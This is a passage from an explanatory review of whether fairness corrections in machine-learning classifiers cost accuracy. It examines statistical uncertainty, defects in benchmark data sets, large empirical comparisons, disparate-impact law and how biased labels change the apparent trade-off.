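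On Adult, the net loss was about 277 correct predictions. Even if the two models had disagreed about all 15,060 people in the test set, the standard error of the net change would have been √15,060, or about 123. The loss is more than twice that, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

For Communities and Crime, whether the loss is statistically significant depends on how often the two models disagreed, which is not reported. If the net loss of ten came from ten disagreements, a result this one-sided would occur by chance about once in 500 tries. If it came from 30 losses and 20 gains, it would occur about one time in five. The loss is significant at the usual 5% level only if the models disagreed on about 20 people or fewer. Similarly, the neural network's one-point loss on COMPAS is significant only if there were no more than about 30 disagreements.

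A small test set can miss a real loss of accuracy. On German Credit, the error-rate version was exactly as accurate as the baseline, but with 5% disagreement between the two, its true accuracy could be three points lower. On Adult, the same result rules out a loss of much more than 0.4 points. A bank would need about 7,700 test records to get the margin of error down to half a point at this rate of disagreement, and of the four data sets, only Adult has that many.

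Fairness gaps are harder to measure than accuracy because they depend on fewer people. Adult's test set has about 15,000 people, but only around 550 are women with high incomes. The equal opportunity gap between men and women has a standard error of about two points, compared with 0.3 for accuracy. The gap's standard error is three to four points on COMPAS and about seven on German Credit. The change in a gap is usually less noisy than a single gap because both measurements use the same people.

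The large reductions on Adult easily pass this check. The neural network's false positive rate gap fell by nine points, and the standard error of that gap is only about half a point because most people in the data have low incomes. The reduction of under four points on COMPAS is much less certain.

### Chance in the trade-off curve

Whether a baseline lies off the trade-off curve is also uncertain, because researchers have to estimate the curve from limited data. In *Achievable Fairness on Your Data With Utility Guarantees*, Taufiq, Ton and Liu (2024) evaluated the same trained model on two test samples from COMPAS and got two different curves. Between accuracies of 62% and 66%, one curve looked clearly worse than the other. Yang and colleagues' logistic regression results on COMPAS fall in this accuracy range.

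Taufiq and colleagues therefore put confidence intervals around the curve. Training a separate model for each balance between accuracy and fairness takes a lot of computing, so they train one neural network that takes the strength of the fairness penalty as an extra input. Changing that input gives a range of models. They measure these models' accuracies and gaps on a calibration set separate from the training data.

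One way to calculate the margin of error uses Hoeffding's inequality. With n people in the calibration set, the true accuracy lies within

√(ln(2/α)/2n)

of the measured accuracy with probability at least 1 − α. For 1,233 people and α = 0.05, the margin is 3.9 points. The usual approximation gives 2.7, but Hoeffding's inequality holds exactly for any sample size. Taufiq and colleagues also use three other kinds of interval, some of which are narrower but hold only approximately.

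The upper end of the interval follows directly from one model's performance. Suppose the bank is 97.5% confident that a model's true accuracy is at least 64%, and also 97.5% confident that its true gap is at most 0.12. Then it can be 95% confident that the smallest attainable gap at 64% accuracy is no more than 0.12, because this model already achieves it. The limit is valid even if the model is badly trained, though it is then less useful.

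The lower end is harder to estimate because a better model might exist that nobody has trained. Taufiq and colleagues estimate the possible shortfall by separately training a few more models, usually two, and lowering the limit if any of them does better. They also prove that, under standard conditions, the shortfall becomes negligible as the training set grows.

Researchers could use these intervals to judge a claim of cost-free fairness before trying a correction. If the baseline's gap is well above the upper limit for its accuracy, a fairer model that is at least as accurate probably exists. If the gap is inside the interval, an apparent reduction in the gap with no loss of accuracy may be due to chance. The tests of influence reweighing did not include this check.

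Chance in training also affects predictions. For their 2024 paper *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, Cooper, Lee and colleagues trained many models on resampled versions of the same data. The predictions for some people changed so often between models that they were practically arbitrary. Once the researchers accounted for this, predictions on most of the common benchmarks looked close to fair before any correction.

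This matters for influence reweighing because deleting part of the training data is a bit like drawing a new sample. Some of the change in the gap could therefore occur whichever examples are deleted. The right comparison is random removal, which Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Oliver used as a control in their pruning experiment. Ideally, a researcher would repeat the random removal many times for each data set.

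### Defects in the data sets

More test records would reduce chance errors, but they would not fix problems in how people collected and coded the data. These problems affect both the baseline and the corrected model, so they don't obviously favour either, but they limit what a bank or a court can learn from results on these data sets.

The public version of *German Credit* has a faulty code table. Grömping traced the errors in *South German Credit Data* (2019), using older descriptions of the same records, which are for loans made between 1973 and 1975. One category described as women who are or were married also contains single men, so the data don't reliably record people's sex. This undermines the German Credit result for sex in the fifty-split re-run, and any other study that compares men and women on this data. Results for age, which Li and Liu used, don't have this problem.

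The people who assembled the sample also included a far higher share of bad loans (30%) than the bank actually had. A model trained on it will overestimate the risk of an ordinary borrower unless the bank adjusts for this. The accuracy figures also depend on this mix and might be quite different among ordinary borrowers.

Results on *Adult* depend heavily on where its creators drew the line between high and low incomes. *Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) pointed out that the $50,000 threshold was the 76th percentile of US income when the data was collected, but the 89th percentile among women and the 88th among black Americans. A model that predicts a low income for every woman is therefore right almost 89% of the time for women. Accuracy can stay high even if the model misses most high-income women, which is the failure that equal opportunity measures.

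Ding and colleagues reconstructed a version of the data with exact incomes and found that the size of the disparities and the effect of fairness corrections changed when they moved the income cutoff. A loss of 1.6 points, or no loss, at $50,000 may therefore be a poor guide to the loss for a lender that cares whether people earn more than $30,000.

The *COMPAS* dataset contains a sampling error. ProPublica meant to follow each defendant for two years, but Barenstein showed in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) that ProPublica kept defendants with less than two years of follow-up if they had been rearrested and dropped them if they had not. This raised the recorded recidivism rate from about 36% to about 45%.

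The error changes what counts as good performance. In the published data, a classifier that predicted no recidivism for everyone would be right about 55% of the time, so the baselines in the re-runs, at 62% to 67%, look clearly better. In a correctly drawn sample, the same classifier would be right about 64% of the time. The trained models would probably score higher on that sample too, but their margin over this classifier could well be smaller, as could the accuracy that a fairness correction puts at risk. A better sample would not solve the separate problem of whether arrests are a good record of crime.

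Credit data have another gap that correcting the records cannot fill. A bank learns whether someone repays only if it gives them a loan, so German Credit contains nobody the bank turned away. Suppose the bank used to demand more of younger applicants. The younger people in its records would then be unusually reliable, and a classifier could have high accuracy and a small fairness gap on past borrowers while misjudging new younger applicants. To detect this, the bank would have to lend to some people it would normally refuse and see who repaid.

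## Do other methods and larger comparisons also find free improvements?

Other researchers have reported reducing disparities without losing accuracy by using fairness penalties, separate thresholds for each group, or better data. Most of these results depend on starting with a model that falls short of the best achievable trade-off between accuracy and fairness, as ordinary models often do. But in broad comparisons, most corrections lowered accuracy. In one comparison of 11,000 models, no method clearly did better than taking the most accurate model and adjusting its thresholds.

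### Searching through the settings

In *Can We Obtain Fairness For Free?*, Islam, Pan and Foulds (2021) define a cost-free correction in almost the same way as Li and Liu. As the baseline, they use the best neural network they could find without any fairness correction.

Their fair networks minimise

average loss + λ × unfairness,

where λ sets how much fairness counts. One version penalises differences between intersecting subgroups, such as black women and white men. The other uses adversarial training, as Zhao and Gordon did, except that the second network guesses people's groups from the classifier's predictions instead of its internal features.

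The full search tried every combination of λ with the network's size, learning rate and other settings. It then picked the fairest model whose validation accuracy was at least the baseline's. A smaller search kept the baseline's settings and varied only λ.

Many models from the full search qualified on COMPAS. Fewer qualified on Adult and on Bank, a data set about a Portuguese bank's marketing campaigns, though Islam and colleagues still call the number considerable. The search that needed less computation found a single model on COMPAS, which qualified on most of the fairness measures, and none on Adult or Bank.

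The table shows how the adversarial models from the full search did on test data, including a fourth data set of patient records from the Heritage Health Prize.

| Data set | People in the test set | Accuracy: baseline | Accuracy: fair model | Demographic parity gap: baseline | Demographic parity gap: fair model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, race | about 1,440 | 68.8% | 69.4% | 0.145 | 0.026 |
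| Adult, sex | about 16,280 | 85.4% | 85.6% | 0.184 | 0.149 |
| Bank, job | about 8,240 | 89.7% | 89.7% | 0.017 | 0.011 |
| Health, age | about 17,110 | 86.0% | 86.4% | 0.397 | 0.389 |

The twelve-point fall in the gap on COMPAS is unlikely to be due to chance, because the gap's standard error is only about three points. The evidence that accuracy rose is weaker. If the two models disagree about 5% of people, chance alone could easily produce a difference in accuracy of one point on COMPAS or 0.3 points on Adult. Only the rise on the health data is larger than chance could easily explain, and there the gap between age groups hardly changed.

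Larger cuts did cost something. On the health data, the adversarial model from the cheaper search narrowed the age gap to 0.308, but its accuracy was 85.5%, half a point below the baseline. On Adult, the same kind of model narrowed the gap between men and women to 0.120 and lost 0.2 points. (For these models, Islam and colleagues had dropped the requirement to match the baseline's accuracy, because so few could.)

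### Was the baseline tuned as hard?

The full search trained 960 versions of each fair model but only 96 of the baseline. Even if fairness penalties had no effect on accuracy, the larger group would probably contain the model with the highest validation score, because there were ten times as many chances for a high score by luck.

This advantage can be roughly estimated. If all the models were truly equally accurate and any two gave different predictions for 5% of the people in the COMPAS validation set, the best of 960 would score about 0.3 percentage points higher on that set than the best of 96. That is enough to put some models in the cost-free region on the validation set, but the gain is due to chance and should not carry over to the test set. Training the baseline ten times at each setting, from different random starting points, would have made the comparison more even.

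The smaller search has the opposite problem. Its baseline was the best of 96 candidates, so the baseline's validation score was probably inflated, and each fair method had only ten attempts to match it. Finding no qualifying models on Adult and Bank is therefore weak evidence that none exist.

Islam and colleagues have two explanations for their results. One is that a fairness penalty reduces overfitting to quirks of the training data, much as an ordinary penalty on large parameters does. COMPAS had the largest gap between training and validation accuracy and the most qualifying models.

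Islam and colleagues tested this on COMPAS by adding layers to the networks. The larger uncorrected networks were more accurate than the fair ones on the training data, but the fair ones were more accurate on the test data at every size. However, the researchers had switched off the usual protections against overfitting for this experiment. The result is good evidence that a fairness penalty can substitute for those protections. The experiment didn't test whether the penalty still helps when a bank uses them properly, and the main search tried only two strengths of each.

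Their other explanation is that several classifiers can make the same number of mistakes, but about different people. One may make two mistakes in the same group, while another makes one in each group. Choosing the second is fairer and no less accurate. This explanation doesn't require a badly trained baseline, and it has become important in discrimination law.

### When the number of places is fixed

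Many public programmes have a fixed number of places, so they can't accept everyone who qualifies, as a lender usually can. *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy* (Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani, 2020) studies four such allocation problems. Three come from the researchers' work with government agencies, and the fourth uses public data from DonorsChoose, a crowdfunding site for schools. *An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems* (Lamba, Rodolfa and Ghani, 2021) tests rival methods on the same problems.

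| Problem | Places | Base rate | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health outreach to people at risk of returning to jail, Kansas | 500 people | 12% | White and non-white |
| Inspections for serious housing violations, San Jose | 500 properties | 43% | Richer and poorer neighbourhoods |
| Support for students at risk of dropping out, El Salvador | 10,000 students | 25% | Over-age students and others |
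| Help for school projects at risk of going unfunded, DonorsChoose | 1,000 projects | 24% | Poorer and richer schools |

A positive outcome here means the person or project needs help. Rodolfa and colleagues measure utility as precision, the share of places that go to those who turn out to need them. Their fairness criterion is equal opportunity, which requires that those in need have the same chance of a place in every group. They measure violations as a ratio of true positive rates, whereas the sections above used a difference.

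Their correction divides the places between groups after the model is trained. It ranks people by the model's score within each group and uses one period's data to calculate how many places each group needs for the true positive rates to match. It then applies those numbers to a later period. This tests whether the correction still works as the population changes, which a random split of old records does not.

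Before correction, white people in need were 40% to 100% more likely than black people in need to get a place in the Kansas programme, depending on the period. After correction, the two groups were about equally likely to get one. In a first experiment, which tested many different models on one period, precision changed by an average of −0.0006, or about a third of a person among 500. Across all four problems, no difference in average precision exceeded one percentage point.

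None of those differences was statistically significant, but their small size is better evidence, because a test on only a handful of periods could have missed a sizeable loss.

A fixed number of places helps limit the loss of accuracy because each extra place for one group comes from the other. If someone with a 52% probability of needing help loses a place to someone with a 48% probability, the expected number of correct choices falls by 0.04. The first exchange barely lowers accuracy because, under a single threshold, the last people admitted from each group have nearly the same score.

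Suppose a programme has 500 places, and 400 people in each of two groups need help. With a single threshold, it reaches 140 of them in one group and 110 in the other. It then takes 30 places from people with an average score of 0.525 and gives them to people with an average score of 0.475.

| | First group: reached | Second group: reached | Gap | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single threshold | 140 of 400 | 110 of 400 | 7.5 points | 50.0% |
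| After 30 exchanges | 124.25 of 400 | 124.25 of 400 | 0 | 49.7% |

The number of exchanges needed also depends on the scores near the threshold. When those scores are around one half, every two exchanges move about one person in need from one group's total to the other's. If the programme were so large that scores near the threshold were around 0.1, it would take about ten exchanges. The programme would then have to swap people further from the threshold, whose scores differ more.

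Rodolfa and colleagues suggest this as a likely reason for their result, but they didn't test it directly. They did vary the number of places in the Kansas programme, and precision was practically the same with and without the correction at every size they tried. If the correction does lower precision more in larger programmes, as they expect, it does so only at sizes beyond those they tried.

Keeping the number of places fixed doesn't guarantee a small loss. Corbett-Davies and colleagues kept the number of detainees fixed but still estimated a substantial rise in violent crime. To equalise false positive rates, they had to replace 14% of the detainees, compared with 6% of participants in the invented programme above. Large initial gaps, or a model that predicts much better for one group than for the other, can require many exchanges with large losses.

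Lamba and colleagues found that only the methods that set a separate threshold for each group consistently removed the disparities without an appreciable loss of precision. Removing the protected attribute from the data had unpredictable effects, and in Kansas it made the models slightly less fair. Picking a fairer model from the many they had already trained usually lowered precision considerably.

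The university's announcement, *Machine Learning Can Be Fair and Accurate* (Aupperlee, 2021), was less carefully qualified. It quotes Ghani as saying, "You don't have to sacrifice accuracy to build systems that are fair and equitable." That claim is well supported for programmes like these four, but it may not extend to a bank that has no fixed number of loans or is not allowed to use group membership in its decisions.

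### Better information about houses

The studies so far change how a model uses its data, while *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* gives the model more data. American counties tax houses in proportion to their assessed value, but they tend to assess cheap houses too high and expensive ones too low. This makes the tax regressive, because owners of cheap houses pay a larger share of their home's value than owners of expensive ones. Fairness in this study means less regressive assessments.

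Poor information is enough to cause the problem. Suppose that an assessor knows little about two houses and values both near the average.

| Sale price | Assessment with little information | Assessment with more information |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $200,000 | $130,000 |
| $300,000 | $200,000 | $270,000 |

With a tax of 1% of the assessment, the first owner initially pays 2% of the house's price and the second pays 0.67%. With better information, they pay 1.3% and 0.9%. The average error falls from 67% of the sale price to 20%, and the tax also becomes less regressive.

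The study used 26 million sales from 2,844 counties between 2018 and 2023. In one experiment, the researchers trained two simple linear models for each of 2,059 counties. One used three features of each property, such as its size and age, and the other used every feature available. Accuracy and fairness both changed significantly in 908 counties, and both improved in 907 of them.

The researchers point out that this comparison has a deliberately weak baseline. Their second experiment started from counties' actual assessments and added public census data about the neighbourhood. Of 1,619 counties, 238 showed significant changes in both measures. Both improved in 229 of these, and in the other nine, one improved at the expense of the other. In the remaining 85% of counties, the census data made no clear difference to at least one of the measures, so the free improvement was far from universal.

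Better accuracy does not always make assessments fairer. For two models with the same average assessment, the paper shows that by one of its measures, the gain in fairness is

½ × (rise in the variance of the assessments + fall in the mean squared error).

A more accurate model can therefore be less fair if its assessments are bunched more closely together. Appeals can also make assessments more accurate but less fair, because successful appeals correct real mistakes, but mostly for richer owners. In Cook County, Illinois, the owners of the most expensive fifth of homes appealed four times as often as the owners of the cheapest fifth.

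These results are consistent with the argument for a trade-off, which compares models that use the same features. They show that a whole profession can fall well short of the best achievable combination of accuracy and fairness for years. In a 2019 survey, only 16% of assessors' offices used statistical models of this kind. A bank that has already spent heavily on its credit model probably has less to gain.

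### Comparing every method with the best baseline

Findings that a fairness correction doesn't reduce accuracy are hard to compare because researchers start from different models. Suppose a plain logistic regression has an accuracy of 80% and a gap of 0.20, and a new fair method reaches 81% with a gap of 0.10. If the new method uses a better kind of model, which would have reached 82% without any fairness correction, then the correction lowered accuracy by one point, even though the new method does better than the logistic regression on both measures.

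Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, separate the two effects with a method they call unprocessing. They take a finished fair model and, ignoring fairness, choose the thresholds for each group that make it as accurate as possible. This shows how good the model's underlying scores are, which lets them compare fair and ordinary models on equal terms.

They trained 11,000 models on six data sets. Five come from modern US census surveys of 0.6 to 2.3 million people each, and the sixth covers medical spending. For each prediction task, they combined four kinds of model with five fairness methods and trained every combination 50 times with different settings. They left out COMPAS and German Credit because of the defects in those data.

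Next they took the model whose unprocessed version was most accurate and adjusted its thresholds to meet equalized odds to different degrees. Within the margin of error, the adjusted versions were at least as accurate as every other model at the same level of fairness.

These results partly support the idea that ordinary models lie below the trade-off curve. Many of the 1,000 models for each task were well below it, including every logistic regression on the two tasks for which Cruz and Hardt show detailed plots. Someone using one of these models could have improved both accuracy and fairness. But most of that gain would come from switching to a better model, and someone who already had the best one would find no free improvement among the other methods.

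Some fair models were more accurate on test data than the ordinary ones. In three of the five census tasks, the model with the best underlying scores was trained with a fairness method. Cruz and Hardt suggest that extra computation may partly explain this, since one of the methods takes about ten times as long to train as the model it corrects. With the same amount of computation, the ordinary models might have been just as accurate.

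Their results cover equalized odds on tabular data. They also depend on using group membership at the time of the decision, so a lender that isn't allowed to use it can't follow their advice directly.

### How often corrections lower accuracy

Chen and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers*, applied 17 standard correction methods to seven standard kinds of model on eight tasks, drawn from Adult, COMPAS, German Credit, Bank and a medical survey. They repeated each combination 50 times with new random splits of the data.

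Accuracy fell significantly in 66% of the combinations. Averaged over eleven performance measures, the share with a significant drop was 53%. Averaged over four fairness measures, the corrections significantly improved fairness in only 46% of the combinations. Chen and colleagues also found that fairness and performance both got worse in 25% of individual runs.

Kamiran and Calders' group weights did the least harm, lowering performance significantly in 27% of cases. They improved both fairness and performance in 27% of runs and made both worse in 12%. This supports Li and Liu's general approach of changing the weights and leaving the records unchanged, though the study didn't include influence reweighing.

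"Significantly" can refer to a small loss here, because Chen and colleagues compare the average change with the spread between random splits. On Adult, their test sets had about 13,600 people, so chance alone moves accuracy by around 0.3 points from one test set to the next. A fall of a quarter of a point could therefore count as a large effect. The 66% is a good estimate of how often accuracy falls, but it doesn't show that the losses matter in practice.

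Their traditional models also used the default settings of a popular software library. If untuned baselines lie below the curve, free improvements should have been easier to find. Accuracy still fell often, which suggests that standard corrections don't produce free improvements by accident.

In *Through the Data Management Lens*, Islam, Fariha and colleagues (2022) tested 18 variants of fairness methods on Adult, COMPAS and German Credit, and also concluded that fair methods generally trade accuracy for fairness. On Adult, the uncorrected model had a much larger gap in demographic parity than in equalized odds, and methods aimed at demographic parity lost more accuracy. We would expect this if closing a larger gap requires larger threshold changes, which lose more accuracy.

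They seem to contradict Cruz and Hardt on one point, since they found that post-processing was 2% to 5% less accurate than methods that act before or during training. But two of their three post-processing methods change decisions at random among people with the same prediction and group, so these methods may be as likely to reverse a decision for someone with a score of 0.95 as for someone with a score of 0.55. Changing the decisions nearest the threshold loses much less accuracy. Cruz and Hardt adjusted thresholds on the scores and allowed small remaining gaps, whereas older comparisons required exact equality.

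In *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off*, Sakata and Fukuchi (2026) still say that post-processing often reduces accuracy substantially. They train a network so that its internal features suit later threshold changes, and report that this consistently beats ordinary post-processing under demographic parity. Because their method changes the underlying model, unprocessing would be a natural way to check how much of the gain comes from better scores.

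*LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (2026) found that conventional fairness methods consistently did better on tables of real data than methods that rely on prompting a large language model. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025) tested eight conventional methods, examining each group's results as well as overall performance, and found that one group's gain came with another's loss.

### Equally accurate models and discrimination law

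Several models may tie for the highest accuracy. Suppose that among the bank's 200 borrowers, ten older and ten younger ones each have exactly a one-half probability of repaying. The bank can approve or reject these 20 people in 2²⁰ ways, or about a million, all with the same expected accuracy. Approving only the ten older ones adds 10 points to the older group's approval rate, and approving only the ten younger ones does the same for the younger group. Switching between these two options can therefore shift the demographic parity gap by 20 points without affecting expected accuracy.

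This is called model multiplicity, where many models are equally accurate but treat individuals or groups differently. Islam and colleagues use an older name, the Rashomon effect. Real scores are rarely tied exactly, but a bank with many applicants close to the threshold and a limited test set will have many models that it can't tell apart by accuracy.

Multiplicity matters in the United States because of the legal doctrine of disparate impact. Under this doctrine, a practice that disadvantages a protected group can be unlawful even if nobody intended this. The business can defend the practice by showing that it serves a legitimate need, but the other side can still win by identifying an alternative that meets the need with less disparity. For a lender, a cost-free correction could be such an alternative if it preserves what the lender needs, which may be profit instead of accuracy.

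In *Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, a 2024 law review article, Black, Koepke, Kim and colleagues argue that, because of multiplicity, the law should require companies to make a reasonable search for a less discriminatory model before they use their own. They reason that if one of equal quality almost always exists, a company that never looked for it can hardly claim that its own model was necessary. The search has to be deliberate because nothing in ordinary training favours the fairer of two equally accurate models, and the models that Lamba and colleagues already had rarely included a fair one that was as precise as the best.

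Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas examined the limits of such a search in a paper the same year. One limit is statistical. Once the outcomes are known, someone can nearly always construct a fairer classifier that would have been just as accurate on those people. In the lending example, approving two more younger repayers and two more younger defaulters would have narrowed the gap without reducing accuracy. But the bank didn't know who would repay, and a rule chosen to fit 200 past borrowers may do worse on the next 200. A claimant should therefore have to show that the alternative works on data that wasn't used to find it.

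They also prove that finding a less disparate classifier at a given level of utility is computationally hard in general, so no known method is guaranteed to find one quickly in every case. Group sizes and base rates also rule out some combinations of accuracy and disparity. These limits make it unreasonable to demand the fairest possible model, but they are a much weaker reason not to search, since approximate methods can find improvements without finding the best model.

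Federal policy has moved away from the disparate-impact doctrine. An April 2025 executive order directed agencies to give its enforcement low priority, and in November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed rules under which the Equal Credit Opportunity Act would no longer support disparate-impact claims. But an executive order can't repeal a statute, and Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991. The Supreme Court recognised it in housing law in 2015. An employer or mortgage lender that ignores a fairer and equally good model therefore faces a clearer legal risk than a bank that makes personal loans.

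## If the recorded outcomes are biased, is the loss of accuracy real?

The standard argument for a trade-off assumes that the recorded outcomes are correct. Wick, Panda and Tristan questioned that assumption in *Unlocking Fairness* (2019). They noticed that researchers often blame unfair models on label bias, where the records are wrong more often for one group, and then score the corrected models against the same biased labels.

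### A perfect model that scores 92.5%

Suppose an employer has records on two groups of 1,000 past applicants each. In each group, 500 people were qualified, but managers marked 150 of the second group's qualified members as unqualified. The table compares four models.

| Model | Accuracy on the records | True accuracy | Demographic parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right about everyone | 92.5% | 100% | 0 |
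| Copies the records | 100% | 92.5% | 0.15 |
| Copies the records, but also approves 150 rejected members of the second group at random | 92.5% | 88.5% | 0 |
| Copies the records, but also approves 150 unqualified members of the second group | 92.5% | 85% | 0 |

If the baseline reproduces the recorded outcomes, the perfect model's measured accuracy is 7.5 points lower, so it does not count as a correction made without losing accuracy. Li and Liu suspect that labels are biased, but their method limits the estimated loss on those same labels. If they are right about the bias, the limit could block the best corrections.

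Bias in the records doesn't prove that a correction helps. Three of the models in the table have no gap and score 92.5% on the records, but their true accuracy ranges from 85% to 100%. The employer can't tell from the records alone which of them is most accurate. A correction raises true accuracy only if it tends to approve the people whom the managers misjudged, which depends on how the mistakes arose.

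### Random mistakes in the labels

Suppose the managers made mistakes at random, so that every qualified member of the second group had a 30% chance of being wrongly marked as unqualified. Someone whose true probability of being qualified is p then has a 0.7p probability of a positive record. The records understate everyone's chances in this group, but ranking its members by their probability of a positive record still puts them in the right order.

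The most accurate rule approves people whose true probability is above one half. In the second group, this corresponds to a recorded probability of 0.35, so the employer should lower that group's threshold to 0.35 and leave the first group's at one half. Approving someone in the second group with a recorded probability of 0.40 lowers the expected number of correct predictions by 0.20, measured against the records. But this person's true probability is 0.57, so the approval raises the true expected number by 0.14.

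Favier, Calders and colleagues (2023), in *How to be fair?*, prove the general relationship. If the chance of a mistake depends only on a person's group and true outcome, then

recorded probability = (1 − u)p + v(1 − p),

where u is the chance that a true positive has a negative record and v is the chance of the opposite mistake. As long as u + v is below 1, a separate threshold for each group is enough to recover the best decisions. The right threshold is (1 − u + v)/2, but the employer doesn't know u or v.

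Demographic parity can substitute for this missing knowledge if the true base rates are equal. Because random label mistakes don't change which people are in the data, a model that gives everyone their true probability will have the same average prediction in both groups, even on the biased records. The employer can adjust the model until the averages match, but approval rates may still differ if one group has more people with scores near the threshold.

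Wick and colleagues tested the idea by simulation, since they had no real data with unbiased labels. In one experiment, they treated the recidivism records in COMPAS as the truth and generated biased labels from them. They trained classifiers on the biased labels, then scored the predictions against both the biased and the original labels, using a version of the F1 score. They also selected the test data so that both groups had the same base rate.

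The fair classifiers sometimes scored lower than the ordinary one on the biased labels. But they scored higher on the true labels, by a margin that grew as the researchers added more bias.

Wick and colleagues then repeated the test without equalising the base rates. Enforcing demographic parity now lowered true accuracy when label bias was small and raised it only when label bias was large. This limits their argument, because demographic parity corrects for biased labels when the groups' true base rates are equal but can introduce new errors when they differ.

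### When people are missing from the records

Records can also be misleading because they leave people out. Suppose each group has 500 strong applicants, who are qualified with probability 0.9, and 500 weak ones, who are qualified with probability 0.1. The first group's records are complete, but half of the second group's qualified members are missing from its records. Those records therefore contain only 275 strong and 475 weak applicants.

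A model that gives everyone the right probability now has an average prediction of 0.50 for the first group and 0.39 for the second. The gap of 0.11 exists only in the records. If the employer adjusts the model to close the gap in the records, the new model will favour the second group among real applicants. Favier and colleagues prove that this kind of distortion occurs whenever missing records make one group look worse and the other group's records are complete, unless the features are unrelated to the outcome.

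This matches what Wick and colleagues found when they removed positive examples of one group from the training data. Two methods that enforced parity on the training data overcompensated and favoured that group. A third method measured parity on a separate, unlabelled sample without this selection bias. It stayed close to parity and was more accurate than the ordinary classifier. An employer could do the same if it knew the features of all its applicants, even without knowing who was qualified.

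In theory, Kamiran and Calders' group weights work better for missing records than for wrong labels. Favier and colleagues show that the weights exactly reverse one kind of selection bias, in which the overall share of positive outcomes stays the same. In the example above that share has fallen, so the weights correct only part of the bias. Qualified members of the second group would count 1.5 times as much as unqualified ones, instead of twice as much. The weights also did less well in simulations than in theory. They were one of the two methods that overcompensated in Wick and colleagues' test, and they fell short in Favier and colleagues' test with random forests, for reasons the researchers could not fully explain.

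### When equal opportunity is the right repair

Requiring equal opportunity can also correct for biased labels, even though it uses those labels to measure fairness. Blum and Stangl (2019) prove this in *Recovering from Biased Data* for several models of bias, including wrong labels and missing positive examples. Under their conditions, which include equal true base rates across groups, the classifier that best fits the biased data while satisfying equal opportunity is also the most accurate on the true labels.

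This can work for the employer because, if the managers' mistakes were random, the 350 people in the second group with positive records are a random sample of the 500 who were qualified. A classifier's true positive rate should then be about the same for the 350 as for the 500, so the employer can measure the equal opportunity gap correctly.

False positive rates are less reliable. Of the 650 people with negative records in this group, 150 were qualified, so a perfect model would appear to have a false positive rate of 23% here and zero in the other group. It would therefore violate equalized odds, which requires false positive rates to be equal across groups.

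Measuring equal opportunity also fails if the features can be used to predict whom the managers misjudged. Suppose the managers overlooked every qualified applicant from one school. A classifier could learn to reject that school's applicants and still approve all 350 people with positive records. The measured gap would be zero, but the true gap would be 0.30. This is a serious problem in practice because historical bias is often correlated with features such as neighbourhood or school.

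### Recorders who are trying to be accurate

In *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, Jiang and Nachum (2019) suppose that the people who recorded the outcomes wanted to be accurate but were biased against some groups. They assume that the recorded labels are as close as possible to the true ones, given a certain amount of bias. They measure closeness with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between probability distributions.

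For demographic parity, the bias therefore multiplies the odds of a positive label, p/(1 − p), by a constant within each group. Labels biased in this way are rarely wrong in clear cases. The table compares this bias with random mistakes, using a constant of 0.54 so that both give the same result for a borderline applicant.

| True probability | Recorded, with random mistakes | Recorded, under Jiang and Nachum's assumption |
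|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.06 |

Jiang and Nachum prove that, with the right weights, training on the biased records is equivalent to training on the true labels, though with a somewhat different mix of people. In this example, a positive record in the affected group should count about 1.86 times as much as a negative one.

The constant isn't known in advance, so their algorithm searches for it by training a classifier, measuring the fairness gap, adjusting the weights and training again. This search assumes that the true labels satisfy the chosen fairness criterion. If they don't, because the groups really differ, the algorithm will still close the gap, but the weights will no longer recover the true labels.

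### Correct labels, but noisier features

*Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?* (Dutta, Wei and colleagues, 2020) sets label bias aside and assumes that the features are less informative about one group. In its example, qualified people in both groups average 4 on an exam. Unqualified people average 0 in the privileged group and 1 in the other, and scores have a standard deviation of 1. If half of each group is qualified, the most accurate cutoffs are 2 for the privileged group and 2.5 for the other.

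The distributions imply that, with these cutoffs, the employer rejects 2.3% of qualified people in the privileged group and 6.7% in the other group. Lowering the second cutoff to 2 satisfies equal opportunity but raises the error rate in that group from 6.7% to 9.1%. If unqualified people in that group also averaged 0, the same cutoff of 2 would be the most accurate, with an error rate of 2.3%.

Dutta and colleagues prove that one can always construct "ideal" distributions on which the fair classifier is also the most accurate. They argue that researchers should measure accuracy on ideal data instead of the biased data they have. But they note that many distributions would satisfy their conditions for being ideal.

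This is weaker support for the claim that the loss isn't real. The labels in the model are correct, so an employer that lowers its cutoff does hire more unqualified people. The ideal distributions describe how well the employer could choose with a better exam, which it doesn't have.

They advise collecting more information. They prove that adding a feature makes a group's outcomes easier to predict if and only if it provides information about the outcome that the existing features don't. In their example, adding a second test on which qualified people average one point higher would reduce the error rate from 9.1% to 7.3% under the same equal opportunity requirement.

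### A data set with two sets of outcomes

The direct way to settle the question is to train on biased labels and test on better ones. Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024) did this in *ABCFair*, using a data set that Lenders and Calders built from the records of 856 school pupils. The data set contains both whether each pupil actually succeeded and guesses about this from people who saw some information about the pupil.

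Defrance and colleagues trained neural networks on the guesses, with various fairness corrections at different strengths, and averaged the results over five random splits. They found the usual trade-off between fairness and accuracy when they scored the models against other guesses, but greater fairness went with higher accuracy when they scored the same models against the pupils' actual outcomes. The methods that had done best on the guesses tended to do worse on the actual outcomes.

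The second finding matters for choosing a method, because a correction that keeps accuracy high by staying close to biased labels will rank too highly on a benchmark that uses those labels. The tests of influence reweighing on German Credit, Adult and COMPAS would have this problem if the labels in those data sets are biased.

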